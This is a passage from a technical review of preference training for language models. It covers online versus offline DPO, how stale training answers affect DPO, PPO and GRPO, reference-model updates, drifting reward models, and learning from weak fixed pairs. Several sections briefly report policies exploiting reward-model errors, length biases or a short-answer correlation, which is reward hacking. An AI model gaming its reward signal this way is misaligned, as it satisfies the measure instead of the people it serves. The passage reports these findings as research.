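The experiments by Tang, Guo, Tajwar, Xu and their colleagues all date from 2024, and most of their policies were small or old even then. In 2025 summarisation tests by Swamy and colleagues, which also used small models, online DPO again did better than offline DPO, except when judging a summary was as hard as writing one. The 2024 experiments didn't cover that condition.

Fresh pairs also did better in experiments on Llama models with 8 billion parameters, though the gap was sometimes smaller. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO trailed online DPO, while semi-online training did about as well as fully online training. Kim, Yun and colleagues found that fixed pairs fell behind only after a second round of fresh ones. In some benchmark comparisons, however, models gained more from a fixed dataset than from their own answers.

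## Experiments that vary the age of the data

Tang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from an online run by varying amounts and showed that training answers can be slightly out of date without doing harm. To measure how old the answers can be before they do harm, researchers vary the number of updates to a policy before it generates new ones.

### Up to 64 updates on one batch

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues ran this experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled a public set of human comparisons with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They then fine-tuned Pythia 410M on example summaries and trained a reward model of the same size on the new labels. They used the small reward model to score summaries during training and the gold model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

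Each run had 256 updates, with 512 summaries per update. In the fully online runs, the policy wrote new summaries before every update. In the other runs, it wrote enough for up to 64 updates at a time. When it wrote enough for 64, it wrote new summaries only four times, and the last update on each batch used summaries from a policy 63 updates old.

PPO's win rate fell as the batches grew, although two updates per batch did almost as well as one. The researchers also estimated each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, based on how improbable the policy's summaries were under that model. When they plotted win rate against divergence, the results for every batch size followed roughly the same curve. Old summaries slowed PPO's progress along the curve but did not lower the win rate at a given divergence. A policy trained on stale summaries therefore resembled one trained on fresh summaries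 for fewer updates.

The researchers compared PPO with RLOO, Best-of-2 and online DPO. RLOO is a simpler relative of PPO that estimates the expected reward from sampled answers instead of with a value network. Best-of-2 imitates the better of two answers. PPO did best with fresh summaries, but its performance dropped sharply as the summaries aged. RLOO's did too, even though the researchers had modified RLOO to cope with older answers. Online DPO tolerated old summaries best. With four updates per batch, it reached a higher win rate at a lower divergence than the other methods, and with 64 updates it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

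Best-of-2 also uses two answers to each prompt, and it deteriorated too, so the second answer alone can't explain online DPO's tolerance of stale data. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers explains it. This contrast can damage a policy when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, but the rejected answers here came from a recent version of the same model.

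Old summaries harmed larger policies less. With online DPO and a 410M reward model, the 2.8B policy came close to its best result even at 64 updates per batch, while some of the 410M policy's results at 16 and 32 updates were far from its best. A larger reward model let a 410M policy reach the same win rate at a lower divergence, but staleness harmed the policy no less. At 64 updates per batch, the smallest reward model produced the highest win rate.

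This tolerance makes it practical to generate answers and train the policy at the same time on separate processors, with the policy always training on answers from one step earlier. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way with online DPO won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, the same share as when generation and training alternated, and training took 38% less time. On school maths problems, a 1B model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of simultaneous generation and training, against 52.2% after 218 minutes when the two alternated.

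When online DPO made two or three updates on each set of 512 summaries, the 410M and 1B policies achieved higher win rates from the same number of summaries, but they moved further from the SFT model for a given win rate. A developer who reuses answers to reduce generation may therefore need to watch the KL divergence more closely than one who uses each answer once, after a short delay.

### Refresh intervals at 8 billion parameters

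Lanchantin and colleagues tested intervals of up to 100 updates on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In their maths experiment, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program compared them with the known solution. The researchers paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong. They also ran GRPO, which trains on all the answers to a problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

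The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Math500 (500 competition problems), held-out problems from NuminaMath (the source of the training problems), and AMC23 (a small set from an American school competition).

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, interval of 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, interval of 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
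| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Generating new answers every 100 updates did as well as generating them at every update. The standard errors are about 1.2 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, so the ranking of the refreshed runs is unreliable. These errors come from sampling each trained model 50 times and don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

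For instruction following, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, chose the best and worst answers to each prompt. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with its correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests. Two versions of GPT-4 judged each test. The headings of the two middle columns in the published table appear to be swapped. The order used below fits how the paper reports errors for each test and matches figures repeated in a later table.

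| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, interval of 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, interval of 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only 24% to 46% on the instruction-following tests. Short intervals again matched online training, except that training with an interval of 10 scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge.

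The instruction-following experiment also isolates the effect of the data's age better than the maths experiment does. In the maths experiment, the refreshed DPO runs updated the reference model whenever they updated the generator, while the offline run kept its original reference model, so part of the gap could come from the reference model. In the instruction-following experiment, every DPO run kept the original reference model, so the large gap there must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is the age of the answers.

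Semi-online training is also used commercially. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its developers retrain the model every week, which limits how long training can take, so they build a set of preference pairs once per phase and reuse it throughout that phase. They say their experience is consistent with research showing that semi-online training can close most of the gap to fully on-policy training.

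### Why 100 updates can be too many

The instruction-following table has no row for an interval of 100 because Lanchantin and colleagues found training at that interval too unstable. The same interval covered very different shares of the two training sets. In the maths experiment, 100 updates used 6,400 problems, less than 3% of the training set. In the instruction-following experiment, 32 updates were a full pass over the prompts, so at an interval of 100 the policy would have trained on each prompt about three times before the generator changed.

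The experiments also used different values of β, 0.1 for maths and 0.01 for instruction following. With the smaller value, the implicit reward margin, before multiplication by β, had to grow ten times as large before a pair lost the same share of its influence, so the policy could move much further on one set of answers. The result doesn't show which difference caused the instability, but it shows that a safe number of updates in one experiment may be unsafe in another.

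DPO training often diverged suddenly in these experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues made this less common by changing a setting of Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Leaving out some corrections, the size of each step is

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\text{average gradient}}{\text{typical gradient size} + \epsilon}.$$

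Adam's constant ε prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradient is consistently about 10⁻⁶, Adam takes 99% of a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸, a common value, but only about 1% when ε is 10⁻⁴, the value in the maths runs. The researchers suspect that a small ε turns near-zero, noisy gradients into steps of almost normal size. DPO's gradients become small when the policy has already separated most of its pairs by a wide margin, which is likely when it trains on the same pairs for a long time. A larger ε slows learning, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can compensate.

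Training on fresh answers caused other problems. When the researchers ran online DPO on maths with a fixed reference model, the answers became drastically shorter and the reward on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's short answers were more often correct than its long ones, and the policy seems to have exploited this as it collapsed. Faster training made the collapse more likely. When the reference model changed along with the generator, training was stable and answers gradually grew longer. In the instruction-following runs, answers grew longer even with a fixed reference model, because Athene-RM-8B tends to reward longer answers more highly. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward.

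The refreshed maths runs also lost variety. The researchers tracked the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. Entropy fell substantially in every maths run except the offline one. That exception may be an artefact, because they measured entropy on answers from the generator, which never changes in offline training. Adding a reward for entropy to the loss did not reliably prevent the fall. Entropy fell less in the instruction-following runs.

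If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, refreshing the data produces few useful comparisons. In the maths experiment, a problem on which all the answers agree produces no pair. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports a related problem in training a model to describe another model's internal activations in words. It ran up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the previous round's model. The descriptions improved a lot in the first few rounds and less afterwards, while repetition within them kept increasing. The paper therefore chose the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which was not necessarily the last.

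### Refreshing once and moving the reference model

Human labellers can't judge new answers every few updates, but they could do so once midway through a run. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a single refresh with Gemma 2B, keeping the total number of preference pairs constant. In the offline runs, the SFT model wrote all the answers. In the runs with one refresh, the SFT model wrote the first half and the partly trained policy wrote the second, so the interval between data collections was 300 updates for summaries and 75 for helpful dialogue.

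BPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy at every refresh, so DPO always measures changes from the model that wrote the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with reference answers that each policy won.

| Training | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| BPO, one refresh | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Online DPO, original reference model | 77.2 | 90.6 |
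| BPO, refresh at every update | 89.5 | 93.5 |

With one refresh, BPO achieved most of online DPO's gain on helpfulness and exceeded it on summaries. But BPO changes both the answers and the reference model. The two online rows separate these effects, at least when both change at every update. On summaries, fresh answers alone added 5 points to offline DPO's result, and updating the reference model added another 12. On helpfulness, these changes added 8 and 3 points, respectively.

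Xu and colleagues asked whether the moving reference model helped simply because it was better than the SFT model. They ran online DPO with a fixed reference model already trained to convergence with BPO, and it still did worse than BPO. They conclude that the policy should stay close to the model that wrote its current answers. But moving the reference model also acts like a smaller β, as in repeated DPO, and they kept β at 0.1 in every run, so online DPO with a smaller β might have closed some of the gap. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the scores would not show whether a policy had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

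Replacing the reference model before every update also resets every pair's gradient weight to one half, its value at the start of training, no matter how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. Because the weight never shrinks, training can keep making progress or become unstable.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a method whose accuracy on Math500 levelled off when the reference model was fixed, at a lower level with β = 0.1 than with β = 0.01. When the reference model was replaced every 160 updates, accuracy kept improving through 8,000 updates at both values of β. In the same comparison, GRPO gained little from replacing the reference model.

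Xu and colleagues, however, found that BPO with a new reference model at every update deteriorated early in training when they trained a LoRA, a small set of extra parameters added to a frozen model. Replacing the reference model with a slowly moving average of the policy didn't help, but training five LoRAs together and merging them did. Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model at every step of online maths training, but didn't need an ensemble. They trained all the parameters and used a much lower learning rate, so it isn't clear which difference made their runs stable. Ko and colleagues also update the reference model in SeRA, but mainly as part of a method for reviewing training pairs.

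### Tolerance in recent reinforcement learning

Several 2026 experiments have measured the same tolerance for stale data in GRPO, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. The loss functions differ from DPO's, but the policies again train on answers generated by their own earlier versions.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports runs in which a 1B model received 32 updates on each batch of solutions to school maths problems. GRPO weights old tokens and, like PPO, clips (caps) the weights. With clipping, final accuracy was 52% to 54%, compared with 52.6% for fresh solutions. Without clipping, accuracy was 3.5 to 6.3 points lower. Weighting the tokens without clipping was no better than ignoring their age, because a few tokens with extreme weights dominated the update.

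Clipping did not always prevent stale data from hurting performance. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO degraded as answers aged and collapsed when they were 32 updates old. The paper's correction controls the alignment of gradients. With it, Qwen3 8B scored 53.7% across seven reasoning tests when trained on answers 16 updates old, against 53.8% with fresh ones. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found a steadier decline. Average accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, even though 80% to 95% of the tokens still passed a check for whether the current policy could have written them.

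The limit also depends on how the policy samples its answers. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026), GRPO with a correction for old answers reached this limit at moderate refresh intervals, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the training answers less random, allowed longer intervals, but only within a certain range of temperatures. A drawback for DPO is that less random answers would also give a judge less to compare.

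Learning rate matters because larger steps take the policy further from its old answers in the same number of updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) proposes a model in which, under certain conditions, runs with different delays collapse when the sum of their learning rates over all updates reaches about the same value. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of the data's age unless the learning rate is also given.

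Even very old answers can contain useful information. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) increased the number of updates per batch to 1,024 with a 7B maths model. As the policy moved away from its old answers, standard clipping discarded more and more of their tokens, and much of the useful information with them. The paper attributes the damage from training on old answers to updates that lower the probability of answers far from what the current policy would write, and DPO's squeezing effect has a similar cause.

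Coding errors may explain some reported differences. *Probe the Harness* (2026) describes a run in which old answers seemed to make PPO clipping fail. The software compared the policy with a recomputed version of itself instead of using the probabilities recorded when the answers were written, so the ratio never left the permitted range and clipping never took effect. The drop in accuracy disappeared once the researchers used a correction based on the recorded probabilities. In another test, the logs recorded each batch's age correctly but did not show that the runs were training on different batches.

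### When the judge gets old

In all these experiments, either a program or a fixed reward model supplied the labels. A reward model's labels can become less accurate over time, while a program's don't. Singhal and colleagues measured this decline with synthetic tasks in which they could calculate the true reward. The four tasks respectively rewarded including words from a list, using many different nouns, writing text to which a larger model assigned a higher probability than a smaller model did, and doing step-by-step arithmetic correctly.

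One experiment used a frozen reward model, trained on 50,000 comparisons, to label new answers for online DPO. As training continued, its labels generally agreed less often with the true reward, especially in the word-list and arithmetic tasks. At some points agreement was about 50%, no better than guessing. Online DPO still outperformed offline DPO in all four tasks, so fresh answers helped even as their labels got worse.

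Updating the reward model on recent answers helped more. Its accuracy stayed above chance throughout training and sometimes improved. In the word-list task, the policy needed 100 new trusted labels to reach a reward that took 300 when it trained on trusted labels alone. The reduction was unclear in the arithmetic task. A few thousand trusted labels, some collected during training, also produced better policies than 50,000 collected in advance.

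Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with the policy's own implicit reward. Training failed to converge in the noun and arithmetic tasks and did poorly in the word-list task, but it produced the best result in the task based on model likelihoods. A separate DPO model trained only on trusted labels judged answers about as well as the reward model, so the failures probably came less from using an implicit reward to judge answers than from the policy learning from its own mistaken labels.

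The evidence on real conversations is weaker. With 500 labels from GPT-4 during training, updating the reward model raised the scores GPT-4 gave faster than the alternatives did. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained this way scored 8.3%, compared with 6.4% for online training on GPT-4's labels alone. In a second experiment, with a different source of trusted labels, it scored only 6.3% on the same benchmark, compared with 10.4% for the comparison method.

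*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chat service that trained a series of reward models as new preferences arrived. These models predicted preferences in later batches with about 55–60% accuracy on one kind of chat data and 50–55% on another. Training on newer data did not noticeably improve accuracy on the older batches, and the developers infer that each batch reflects fairly distinct preferences. A reward model in such a service may therefore become outdated through changes in people's comparisons as well as in the policy's answers.

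Refreshing the data can hurt when the labels are poor. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) reports three rounds of iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with different amounts of label noise. With clean labels, the model's score rose from 58.2 after the first round to 63.9 after the third. At a noise level of 0.3, it rose from 53.0 to 55.4 and then fell to 53.2, and at 0.7 it fell from 49.2 to 42.8. Each round inherits the errors of the one before. At the 0.3 noise level, using a weighted blend of earlier models as the reference model raised the score to 58.9.

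An accurate preference model can also provide some of the benefit of fresh data without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, started offline DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO from the same data. Iterative DPO did better, but its separate reward model also scored generated answers more accurately than the offline policy's implicit reward did. They then kept the original answers and trained the policy on both the original binary preference labels and a preference model's estimate of how likely each answer was to win. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

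### Pairs left over from a replaced model

Commercial datasets are used for much longer than a few hundred updates. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a company replaces the whole model. Professional editors at Amazon had corrected an older system's translations, and the researchers wanted to use these corrections to train its successor, GPT-OSS 120B. In each pair, the corrected translation was the winner and the old system's output was the loser.

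The editors had revised the old system's output rather than translating from scratch, so their corrections kept much of its wording. Of about 24,000 English–Hindi corrections, 55% were closer to the old system's output and 24% were closer to the new model's. The new model's own translations were usually better overall than the corrections, but the corrections followed Amazon's style guide more closely. The preference labels were still right, since each correction improved on the old output, but the corrections were no longer good examples to follow.

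DPO on these pairs did not improve the translations. The researchers measured the share of translations that passed seven quality checks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. For Hindi, this share fell by 0.4 percentage points after DPO, well within the variation between evaluations, and rose by 1.8 points after training the model to imitate the corrections.

The paper's own method, StalePO, produced a gain of 14.9 points. It lowers the probability of both the old output and its correction, but lowers that of the old output more, so the model learns from the difference without imitating either. It also adds a penalty whenever the model becomes less likely to give its own original translation. Another term limits how much the probabilities can change at each token. Without that term the gain was 7.4 points, and none of the three parts produced a clear gain alone. Professional translators who checked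 2,000 segments found an overall improvement of 13.8 points.

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in Claude's ratings and 3.5 in the translators' ratings, partly because the model left some passages untranslated. The Hindi result also depended on the researchers keeping only corrections that modernised the style or fixed punctuation. With unfiltered English–Turkish corrections, the gain was 4.6 points. Dhaipule and colleagues note that their method can't improve a model that already beats the old corrections in every respect, and that it is the wrong choice when the corrections are better overall, because it pushes the model away from them.

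## Benchmark comparisons in which fixed data did as well or better

A policy's own answers reflect its current behaviour, but they are only as good as the policy. A weak model may therefore learn more from a fixed set of answers by stronger models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, found that some models learned more from fixed data and others learned more from their own answers.

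### Two rounds in four orders

The main experiment started from three models. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, had gone through only SFT, on chatbot conversations. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was a raw language model, and the researchers gave it similar SFT.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, which has four models' answers to each prompt. Each pair matched the answer GPT-4 rated highest with one of the other three, picked at random. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote two answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers, labelled both sets, so a difference in judges can't explain the results. Each model went through two rounds of DPO, in all four possible sequences of on-policy and off-policy data. At the start of each round, the current policy became the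 reference model.

Each round took about 480 updates, and the model wrote all its answers before the round began, so even the on-policy pairs were hundreds of updates old by the end. In the first round, both datasets were fixed and differed only in the source of the answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
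| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own answers, then own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Sun and colleagues report that in the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers, but the differences for Phi-2 are small. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

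Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh answers help most when training has to change a model a lot. Zephyr's result seems to conflict with this, because the model did change a lot, and training on UltraFeedback more than doubled the average length of its answers. But Tajwar and colleagues also showed that on-policy learning does little to promote good answers that the policy almost never gives, and two samples per prompt from a model that wins 8% of comparisons will seldom include such an answer.

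After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from further training on its own answers but only 3.0 from further training on UltraFeedback. Starting with other models' answers can be risky, however. With the SLiC-HF loss, but not with DPO, Llama's score fell from 28.9 after a round on UltraFeedback to 12.7 after a further round on its own answers.

### Two stages and a test for telling them apart

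Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the *preference injection stage*, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and rarely writes a good answer, so it needs varied pairs from other sources. In the *preference fine-tuning stage*, it can already write good answers and gains more from high-quality ones, which it can generate itself. By their account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round on UltraFeedback, and Phi-2 never reached it.

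They also propose a test to determine which stage a model is in before training. The model writes two answers to each of 2,000 prompts, and PairRM compares each answer with each of the dataset's two answers. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on the model's answers, and otherwise on the dataset. The test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass over the data.

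The derivation starts from an ideal distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The researchers want to know whether the policy or the dataset is closer to this ideal. They can't calculate either distance, so they ask how often each source's probabilities would rank two answers in the same order as the judge, PairRM. They assume that each source gives its own answers a higher probability than the other's, which was true of the policies in 84% to 96.5% of comparisons. Under that assumption, the policy's ranking matches PairRM's exactly when PairRM ranks the policy's answer higher. The test therefore measures only which source's answers PairRM ranks higher, not how varied those answers are.

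At the start, Llama's answers won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The published formula for the score reverses the two sides, but the algorithm and the results both fit this reading.) Adding Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B brought the number of starting points for DPO to 15, and the test correctly identified the better data source for 14 of them. In four of those 14, the two sources gave results within 0.6 points of each other.

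The test was wrong only for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Its new answers won 58% of comparisons, yet it then gained 8.5 points from UltraFeedback and only 5.5 from its own answers. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Those comparisons were harder, because the opponents were only UltraFeedback's winners. But Zephyr had also just trained on PairRM's labels, so it may have learned to write answers that PairRM ranks higher than GPT-4 Turbo does. If so, the test becomes less reliable the longer a model trains on one judge's labels.

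Part of the pattern may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model gains more from data it hasn't yet trained on. A second round on UltraFeedback reuses the pairs from the first, whereas the model's own answers are new each time. In the second round, Zephyr always did better with the source it hadn't used in the first. Novelty can't explain Llama's results, because Llama gained more from its own answers in every case.

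### Better answers or more varied pairs

UltraFeedback might have helped Zephyr simply because its answers were better than Zephyr's. To check this, the researchers built a third dataset, in which Llama 3 8B Instruct generated both answers to each prompt. These answers were off-policy for Zephyr and better than UltraFeedback's. GPT-4 Turbo rated a randomly picked Llama answer above UltraFeedback's winning answer 58.8% of the time, after correction for length.

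| Pairs written by | Zephyr's gain, starting from SFT | Zephyr's gain, after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Several models (UltraFeedback) | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, training on the better answers produced less than half of UltraFeedback's gain, so answer quality can't explain why UltraFeedback was effective. Sun and colleagues attribute its effectiveness to the variety within its pairs, which they measure as the difference between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. During training, this difference varied widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for pairs written by a single model. The measure is crude, because two equally good answers of different lengths would count as varied. But UltraFeedback's pairs usually differ more in substance, because two different models wrote them.

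The last two rows of the table give an estimate of how much it matters that a model wrote its own training answers. Llama's pairs and Zephyr's had similarly little variety. In the first round they produced almost the same gain, even though Zephyr's answers were much worse than Llama's. In the second round Zephyr's pairs produced 4 points more. By then the two sources were of similar quality according to PairRM, with Zephyr's answers beating UltraFeedback's 66% of the time and Llama's beating them 62% of the time. Being on-policy may have made up for the lower quality of Zephyr's answers in the first round, though a single run of each kind is thin evidence.

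### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate the preferred answers in the remaining pairs lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas training it with DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5.

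According to the *delta learning hypothesis*, preference training can move a model in the direction from the losing response to the winning one, and beyond it. The hypothesis covers pairs whose winning response is no better than what the model already writes, so imitating that response would not help and could do harm.

Geng and colleagues tested this with an artificial goal, changing the number of bold headings in Llama 3.2 3B's answers, which averaged 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged. The pairs set no limit on how far the policy should move, and it extrapolated far beyond its data, as Pythia did when it learned from slightly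 longer winners to write answers twice as long.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier, the student, which is trained to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. The student and both teachers are each represented by a direction in space, and their accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. On average, an update moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the correct direction, this difference points partly the right way, even if both teachers are worse than the student. In a space with many dimensions, the teachers' errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's.

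Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, each classifier's direction has length 1, and all their errors point in unrelated directions. If training adds 0.1 times the difference between the teachers to the student, its accuracy rises to 80.2%. Adding 0.5 times the difference lowers accuracy to 76.6%, because by then the student has also picked up the teachers' errors. Training therefore has a best stopping point, which fits the early peaks in quality that researchers have measured in DPO runs.

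### Pairs from small models

The hypothesis also held in a realistic training run. Geng and colleagues took Tülu 3 8B after SFT and gave it new preference pairs for its original prompts. In the original data, large models generated many of the answers and GPT-4o scored them, at a cost of about $10,000. In the new data, Qwen 2.5 3B generated every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one, and no judge scored them. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

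| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various models | 63.0 |

The size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, is sometimes wrong, but GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average benchmark score of 62.9. The recipe also worked as well as the original preference data for another open model, OLMo 2 7B.

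To see how large the difference in quality within a pair has to be, the researchers trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu improved more as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew, up to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further improvement. The quality of the preferred answers mattered mainly when it was well below that of Tülu's own.

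Tülu got worse when the 72B model wrote the preferred answers and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. All three models were much stronger than Tülu, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour. Tang and colleagues' policies also gained little from pairs that a much better policy had written.

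The preferred response in a pair can also be worse than the rejected one on a quality that nobody checked. Qwen 3B is easier to trick into giving harmful answers than Qwen 1.5B, and training Tülu to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu data lowered it to 79.1.

These results show that preference pairs can remain useful after the policy can write better answers than both in the pair, which is encouraging for anyone with an old dataset. But most of these experiments compare one fixed dataset with another. None trained a model on pairs in which it had written both answers, so they don't show that weak fixed pairs are as good as fresh ones. The closest test used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers as winners and answers from a 3B model in the same family as losers, and the average score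 rose by only 0.4 points. Ordinary DPO also produced no improvement on the correctly labelled translation pairs that Dhaipule and colleagues studied, perhaps because the winner and loser were too similar.

### Two studies that favour the model's own answers

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, changed the source of the answers but kept the same prompts and reward model. They trained EuroLLM 9B, a European multilingual model, in seven languages. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 answers, which the reward model scored. The highest-scoring answer was the winner, and the one closest to two standard deviations below the mean score was the loser. They then repeated the training with answers from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model.

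They trained EuroLLM on each language separately and on all seven together, which gives 14 results on a set of structured tests, mostly of knowledge and reading comprehension. Trained on its own answers, EuroLLM improved in 10 of the 14, by up to 3.6 points. Trained on aya-3B's answers, it improved in 8, by up to 1.7 points. The average change was about 0.5 points with its own answers and 0.1 with aya-3B's. In Danish, aya-3B's answers produced the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with about 1 from EuroLLM's own.

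Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the answers matters more than their quality, but the swap changed both. The reward model gave aya-3B's answers lower scores on average. The researchers also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM, so its 64 answers to a prompt probably differed less and left a smaller gap between winner and loser. Under the delta learning hypothesis, a smaller gap alone would reduce the gain. The researchers tested the swap in only one direction.

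In the same study, a fixed dataset did better than continual sampling on the Danish tests. Offline DPO on EuroLLM's initial answers gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. The researchers think the online policy exploited the reward model's errors. But they generated only 16 answers per prompt in the online run to save computing time, and they describe the result as suggestive.

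Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, on pairs collected for a different family of models. Plain DPO made slow progress. To make the pairs more suitable, they then tried the remedy that Rafailov and colleagues had suggested, running SFT on the winners first and using the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. With this change, DPO was more stable, reached the lowest loss and ranked the most pairs correctly.

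Yu and colleagues give no benchmark scores for this comparison, and both of their measures come from the training pairs. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on such pairs was a poor guide to answer quality. SFT on the winners also harms the model when the winners are worse than its own answers, as the 8-point drop for Llama 3.1 shows. In *CROCO*, SFT on aya-3B's own best answers lowered its average in every language, by up to 10.6 points, while DPO on pairs containing the same winners never changed it by more than 0.6. The SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times higher, which probably accounts for some of that damage. A developer with an old dataset should therefore compare its winners with the current model's answers before using them for SFT.

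### What could reconcile the results

The results disagree partly because researchers turn a model's own answers into pairs in different ways. Sun and colleagues took two samples and labelled one the winner. If the scores of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, two random answers differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. The winner and loser that Zhang and colleagues picked from 64 samples would differ by more than 4. Zephyr might have learned more from its own answers if it had generated 64 per prompt.

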